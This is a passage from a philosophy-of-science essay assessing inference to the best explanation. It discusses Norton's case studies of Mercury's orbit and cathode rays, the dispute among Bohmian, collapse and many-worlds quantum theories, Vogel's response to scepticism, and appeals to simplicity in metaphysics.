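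Other writers have adopted Lipton's rule without his argument that it leads to the truth. For instance, *An introduction to many worlds in quantum computation* (2008) states that we choose the theory that best explains what we observe, and cites the 2004 edition of Lipton's book.

### Mercury and the cathode rays

The objection from the background should be most useful where scientists have a well-tested background. John Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, examines several famous inferences to the best explanation and concludes that explanatory quality contributed very little to them. He thinks philosophers have misled themselves with examples about human actions. Lipton, for instance, inferred from prints in the snow that somebody had passed on snowshoes. The rival explanations he mentioned, a trained monkey and an environmental artist, are more far-fetched than the rivals scientists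 usually face.

Mercury's orbit is one of Norton's cases. In 1915 the astronomer Erwin Freundlich reviewed the existing explanations for the 43 seconds of arc per century in the orbit's drift that Newton's theory left unexplained. One or more undiscovered planets near the Sun could have caused it, but astronomers would have seen them. A flattened Sun could also have caused it, but the Sun would have had to be much flatter than it looks. Asaph Hall had proposed that gravity weakens with distance r as 1/r²⁺ᵟ instead of 1/r², where δ = 0.0000001574. Under this law an orbit turns by about πδ radians, or 0.102 seconds of arc, per revolution. Mercury makes 415 revolutions a century, so its orbit would turn by about 42 seconds of arc. But the Moon makes about 1,337 revolutions a century, so the same law would turn its orbit by an extra 136 seconds of arc, and astronomers' theory of the Moon was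 too accurate to allow that.

Hugo von Seeliger's explanation took the most work to refute. Astronomers thought the zodiacal light, a faint glow around the Sun, came from thinly spread matter, and Seeliger suggested that the gravity of this matter was turning Mercury's orbit. Freundlich compared the amount of matter this required with what astronomers knew about the glow and about how much such dust would slow the planets, and concluded that there was far too little of it.

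Later that year, Einstein showed that in general relativity an orbit turns by

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

radians each time round, where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, a half the length of the orbit and e a measure of how elongated it is. Astronomers knew all these numbers already. They give 43 seconds of arc a century for Mercury, and Einstein had nothing to adjust. Norton says that an explanation takes on an "evidential debt" when it needs a supposition for which there is no independent evidence, such as Hall's δ or Seeliger's matter. Einstein's had no such debt. Even so, Einstein claimed only "an important confirmation" of his theory, and his contemporaries didn't infer from Mercury alone that it was true.

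Norton uses a thought experiment to show how little general relativity's loveliness mattered. If nineteenth-century astronomers had found Vulcan exactly where they expected it, Newton's theory would have accounted for the whole of Mercury's motion. General relativity, which adds 43 seconds of arc whether or not Vulcan exists, would have been just as lovely but in serious trouble.

I think the thought experiment shows only that loveliness can't save a theory from contrary evidence. Lipton could agree, since he meant IBE for choosing among theories that fit the data. Norton's evidential debts are also hard to separate from the explanatory virtues. Many people would say that Einstein's explanation was lovelier than Hall's because it had no adjustable number. Norton endorses Hermann Weyl's 1921 judgement that general relativity owed more to its coherence than to the observations, and adds that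 our aesthetic appreciation still gives the theory its strongest support. That is hard to reconcile with his view that loveliness is overrated. But he shows that Freundlich needed facts about the Moon, the Sun and the zodiacal light to eliminate the rivals, and that a general preference for lovely explanations could not have replaced those facts.

Norton's other case is cathode rays, the beams that cross a nearly empty glass tube under high voltage. In 1894 Philipp Lenard took the rays to be a process either in matter, as sound is, or in the ether, as physicists then believed light to be. He sent them through a vacuum so good that every known process in matter would have stopped. They kept going, so he concluded that they were a process in the ether. He knew that magnets bend the rays much as they would bend a stream of charged particles, but he thought the resemblance was superficial because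 the amount of bending didn't depend on the gas in the tube or its pressure. Heinrich Hertz had also found that the rays didn't move a delicately balanced magnet, although a stream of charge should have. So a physicist could accept that the particle theory explained the bending and still have good reasons to reject the theory.

J. J. Thomson's main argument against the ether theory was that a uniform magnetic field couldn't bend a wave. A wave changes direction when one side of it travels faster than the other, which is how light curves upwards over a hot road and produces a mirage. A uniform field is the same everywhere, so it couldn't make one side travel faster. But a field of strength B exerts a constant force on a particle with charge e, mass m and speed v, at right angles to its motion. The particle therefore moves in a circle of radius mv/eB, and the rays do follow circles.

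Thomson's particles were electrons, and his theory prevailed. But in 1927 Clinton Davisson and Lester Germer found that electrons scattered from a nickel crystal form patterns as waves do. In quantum mechanics, a magnetic field acts on an electron's wave in a way nobody had thought of in the 1890s, and the wave bends just as a particle would. Norton concludes that Thomson's inference was as good as any but reached the wrong answer because his background assumptions were wrong.

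The case fits Lipton's account better than that verdict suggests. Thomson's background beliefs were mostly near the truth, and he correctly ranked his own theory above Lenard's, since the rays do consist of tiny charged things and there is no ether. His mistake was to rule out waves altogether when he had excluded only the kinds that physicists then understood. Norton also finds that in most of his examples, scientists first show that their theory does better than its rivals and then assume, often without saying so, that there are no others.

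Norton quotes Timothy Day and Harold Kincaid, who said that in appeals to the best explanation "it is the substantive assumptions that do the real work". If they are right, Lipton's claim that loveliness is a guide to truth is in trouble, but his objection from the background is not, since it makes a very similar point. The more scientists' rankings depend on particular facts about the Moon or the ether, the more the reliability of those rankings depends on getting the facts right.

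### Three theories of the quantum world

Physicists' background in quantum mechanics is at least as well tested as Thomson's was, but it hasn't led them to agree on what the theory describes. Egg and Saatsi (2021), in *Scientific realism and underdetermination in quantum theory*, explain the difficulty with three claims that Tim Maudlin identified as inconsistent:

- The wave function, the mathematical object that physicists use to describe a system, gives a complete description of it.
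- The wave function always changes according to an equation such as Schrödinger's, which is linear.
- Measurements have definite results.

To see the conflict, consider an electron's spin, which always comes out "up" or "down" when somebody measures it. A good instrument reads "up" for an electron whose spin is up and "down" for one whose spin is down. But an electron can also be in a combination of the two, called a superposition. Because the equation is linear, the instrument must then go into a superposition as well:

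(a · up + b · down) × ready → a · up × reads "up" + b · down × reads "down"

Nobody sees an instrument in such a state. Textbooks avoid the problem by adding that the wave function collapses to a single result whenever somebody makes a measurement, but they don't explain what counts as a measurement.

Each of the main theories gives up one of the three claims. In Bohm's theory, the wave function is an incomplete description, because particles also have definite positions. Collapse theories change the equation so that wave functions collapse by themselves, very rarely for a single particle but almost at once for an object as large as an instrument. In the many-worlds theory, which goes back to Hugh Everett in 1957, both results happen, in different branches of the world. If the three theories make the same predictions, at least two of them are successful but false, which is a difficulty for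 the miracle argument.

In *Can We Quarantine the Quantum Blight?*, Callender compares our standards for a scientific theory to a dial. At the lowest setting, a theory only has to be consistent, so even Descartes' demon qualifies. Turning the dial up to require usefulness, unity and simplicity rules out the demon. At a setting most people would accept, only evolutionary theory remains in biology, but three very different theories remain in quantum mechanics.

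In *The sky is blue, and other reasons quantum mechanics is not underdetermined*, Wallace (2022) denies that the three theories fit the same data. Bohm's theory and the best-known collapse theories deal with a fixed number of slow-moving particles. Most of the evidence for quantum mechanics involves light, or particles that appear and disappear, and physicists need quantum field theory to describe these. For example, the sky is blue because air molecules scatter blue light about six times as strongly as red. Wallace argues that neither Bohm's theory nor the collapse theories can yet reproduce the full quantum account of this scattering, so only unmodified quantum mechanics, which he interprets as Everett did, fits the evidence.

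Callender accepts that this is a serious problem for Bohm's theory, but he regards all three as still-developing research programmes and hopes that each will overcome its difficulties. Experiments can also count against them. Collapse theories imply that matter gives off faint X-rays, and physicists have already excluded some versions by searching for this radiation. Wallace seems right about the present evidence. A theory that may one day account for the colour of the sky doesn't yet fit the data as well as one that already does. This reason for preferring Everett is about fit with the evidence, not loveliness.

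Where all three theories work, the objection from the background helps no more than it did with the solar system's absolute velocity. Bohmians and Everettians use the same instruments and the same rule for calculating probabilities, so a reliable background favours neither. Lipton's argument therefore supports confidence in quantum mechanics over the physics it replaced, but not in many worlds over Bohm's theory. Callender finds it hard even to identify a common core of beliefs about unobservable things, since mathematics that some physicists treat as fundamental is, for Bohmians, only a convenient way to summarise measurements.

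The physicist David Deutsch has used inference to the best explanation to argue for many worlds. A quantum computer could in principle factorise a 250-digit number by a calculation that, on Deutsch's account, involves about 10⁵⁰⁰ interfering universes. The visible universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so Deutsch asks where the computer factorised the number, if not in many worlds. A Bohmian can answer that the wave function explains the computation, since Bohm's theory has the same wave function as Everett's and its branches interfere in the same way in both. The computer's success therefore doesn't settle their disagreement about whether these branches are worlds.

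People also disagree about what a good explanation is. *Many-Worlds* (2023) argues that many philosophers reject the many-worlds theory because it offers a type of explanation they don't accept, even though it may be the most straightforward realist reading of the mathematics. The physicist Jean Bricmont finds Bohm's theory clearer and more explanatory. Hungerford's objection therefore applies to a current scientific dispute. Lipton's answer is that people who seem to disagree about explanations are often asking different questions, but that doesn't apply here because the rival theories are meant to explain the same measurements. Egg and Saatsi conclude that it "remains murky" how realists could rationally compare the virtues of such explanations.

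Arroyo and Arenhart (2025), in *Antirealism in sheep's clothing*, argue that virtues of this kind give no reason to believe a quantum theory's account of what exists. Their target is Alyssa Ney's version of wave function realism. The wave function of two particles depends on six coordinates, three for each particle, and Ney takes it to be a real field in a six-dimensional space. When two particles are entangled, describing each one separately leaves out something about the pair, which makes the world hard to understand piece by piece in ordinary space. In Ney's larger space, the facts about the individual points together determine all the other facts, and nothing acts at a distance.

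Ney acknowledges that other accounts can accommodate entanglement. She recommends her own because it fits our intuitions and may help research, and she calls these reasons "unabashedly pragmatic". Arroyo and Arenhart reply that such reasons can justify using a framework but not believing that it is true, so an anti-realist has no reason to object to Ney's realism. They also quote Wallace, who asks why intuitions that evolved for the everyday world should be reliable about fundamental physics.

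This is a good objection to trusting intuition, but it doesn't apply to every virtue. On Bohm's theory, the velocity of one particle can depend instantly on the position of another one light years away. Many physicists dislike this because it fits badly with relativity, one of the best-tested theories we have, and not because they find it strange. Bohmians answer that nobody could use the effect to send a signal, so the objection isn't decisive. Lipton's argument still supports objections of this sort, because they rest on background theories that have succeeded elsewhere. Tulodziecki (2025), in *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues*, is more hopeful in general, and holds that theoretical virtues can help to resolve actual cases of underdetermination in scientific practice. They are most likely to do so when scientists can say why a virtue should indicate truth in that case, as they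 can for fit with relativity.

### Are we brains in vats?

Wallace warns that if physicists had to choose among quantum theories by simplicity and elegance, the debate would become as inconclusive as metaphysics. Many metaphysicians, however, consider these criteria respectable. Dellsén notes in *Abductive Reasoning in Science* (2024) that several philosophers, including Timothy Williamson, think we should judge philosophical theories by how well they explain "data" such as our judgements about imaginary cases.

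Jonathan Vogel used IBE in 1990 to answer scepticism about the external world. The sceptic says that a computer might be feeding your brain all your experiences, and that you have no reason to prefer the ordinary explanation of them because they would be the same either way. Vogel argued that the ordinary explanation is better because it needs fewer basic assumptions. Suppose the computer keeps a record for every object you seem to see, including a number for the object's position. Two real billiard balls can't be in the same place at the same time, and this requires no special law. But two records could contain the same number, so the computer needs an extra rule to stop this. Vogel thought the sceptic's story would need extra rules wherever the ordinary one relies on the nature of space and shape.

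Vogel's argument works against a sceptic who claims that the two explanations are equally good. To conclude that we are probably not brains in vats, we also need a reason to think that explanations with fewer rules are more often true. We can't rely on the past success of simple explanations, as we can in science, because if the sceptic is right, every simple explanation that ever seemed to succeed did so inside the computer's program. Lipton's argument can't help either, because it requires background beliefs that are mostly near the truth, and the sceptic questions all of them at once. Relying on those beliefs here would also be a clear case of what Lipton called self-certification, like checking an instrument only by its own readings.

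Elliott, in *Inference to the Best Explanation and the New Size Elitism*, gives a reason to doubt that Vogel's argument depends on explanation at all. The creationist Barry Setterfield maintains that the universe is less than 10,000 years old and that we can see stars millions of light years away because light used to travel much faster. Almost everyone rejects this as implausible, but Elliott says that if it were true, it would explain why distant stars are visible as well as the accepted account does. Elliott argues that simplicity and scope, similarly, may be good guides to what to believe but don't measure how much understanding a theory would give if it were true, which is what Lipton meant by loveliness. By the same reasoning, if a computer were producing our experiences, its extra rules would be part of a good explanation of them. Vogel can still say that the ordinary explanation is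 simpler, but must then defend simplicity as a sign of truth without relying on Lipton's argument. Elliott's argument seems less convincing for some of Lipton's other virtues, such as mechanism. If two theories were both true, the one that described in more detail how a cause works would surely give more understanding.

### Simplicity in metaphysics

Metaphysicians often appeal to simplicity even when they aren't answering a sceptic. Theodore Sider has argued that, fundamentally speaking, nothing has parts. There are particles arranged in the shape of a table, but they don't make up a further object, the table. Part of his case is that we can then describe the world without the notion of a part, which makes our basic theory simpler. L. A. Paul also values simplicity, but proposes that the world consists of properties, which combine as parts of a whole into particles and everything else. Paul's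 theory is simple because it has only one basic kind of thing. So simplicity counts in favour of both theories, although they disagree about whether anything has parts.

Paul defends the method by comparing metaphysics with science. Scientists build models of the world and choose among them partly for their simplicity and explanatory power, and metaphysicians do the same to answer more general questions. If these virtues lead scientists towards the truth, Paul argues, we need a special reason to think they don't do so in metaphysics.

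Norton's histories suggest a difference between theory choice in science and in philosophy. Hall's altered law of gravity was simple enough, but the Moon's motion refuted it. Astronomers found the unseen planet that Le Verrier proposed to explain Uranus's orbit, but not the one he proposed for Mercury's. Scientists learn from such results where they can trust simplicity. If there were no tables but only particles arranged in their shape, everything would look the same, so nobody has found out whether the simpler theory of parts is true. A metaphysician who relies on simplicity is therefore relying on its record with other questions.

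Philosophers do have some independently checked background beliefs. Logicians can prove that a theory contradicts itself. Physics also bears on some philosophical questions, such as whether only the present exists. According to special relativity, a person strolling towards the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, and a person sitting on a bench differ by about four days over which events there are happening now. A philosopher who says that only the present exists has to explain whose present this is. She could add a single true present that no experiment can detect, but it would be the same kind of addition as Newton's absolute velocity. Well-tested physics therefore gives us a reason to rank one philosophical theory below another, even if it doesn't refute the lower-ranked theory.

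It is doubtful that philosophers are reliable judges of questions that physics and logic don't settle. Lipton could assume reliable ranking because his opponent had granted it, but a critic of metaphysics has no reason to grant it and can point to how much philosophers disagree. If experts divide among three incompatible theories and the most popular has 45% of them, then at least 55% have put a false theory first. A defender can reply that the other 45% may still be excellent judges. But philosophers would need some way to tell which group judges well, and appealing to the theoretical virtues won't help if both groups already rely on them.

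Fischer (2014) argues in *Why it doesn't matter whether the virtues are truth-conducive* that critics ask too much of the virtues. On Fischer's account, we use IBE to settle two separate questions. The first is whether our list is likely to include a true hypothesis, and we can infer that it is if at least one hypothesis would explain the facts satisfactorily. The second is which hypothesis is likely to be the true one, and we choose the one that does best on conservatism, modesty, simplicity, generality and predictive power. Many critics claim that even if we knew one of the hypotheses was true, these virtues wouldn't help us identify it. Fischer replies that this criticism assumes a model of IBE we have no reason to accept.

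Some of these virtues are easy to defend without assuming that lovely theories tend to be true. A modest hypothesis claims less, so it has fewer ways of being false, and a conservative one agrees with what we already believe, which is a good sign if our beliefs are mostly true. But these defences don't cover simplicity, and a more general theory is less modest because it claims more. The defence of conservatism also requires true background beliefs, as Lipton's argument does. In metaphysics, conservatism would count against Sider's view, because most people believe that tables exist.

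Dellsén warns that the bad-lot objection threatens philosophy as well as science, and that philosophers may have to reconsider how they argue. It does threaten ambitious theories like Paul's, which may have rivals that nobody has thought of. But many philosophical questions have only two possible answers. Either some things have parts or nothing does, and either there is an external world or there isn't. In such cases philosophers can be certain that the truth is on their list, which physicists comparing theories of gravity can't be. To choose between the two answers, philosophers still need a reason to think that the simpler one is more likely to be true.
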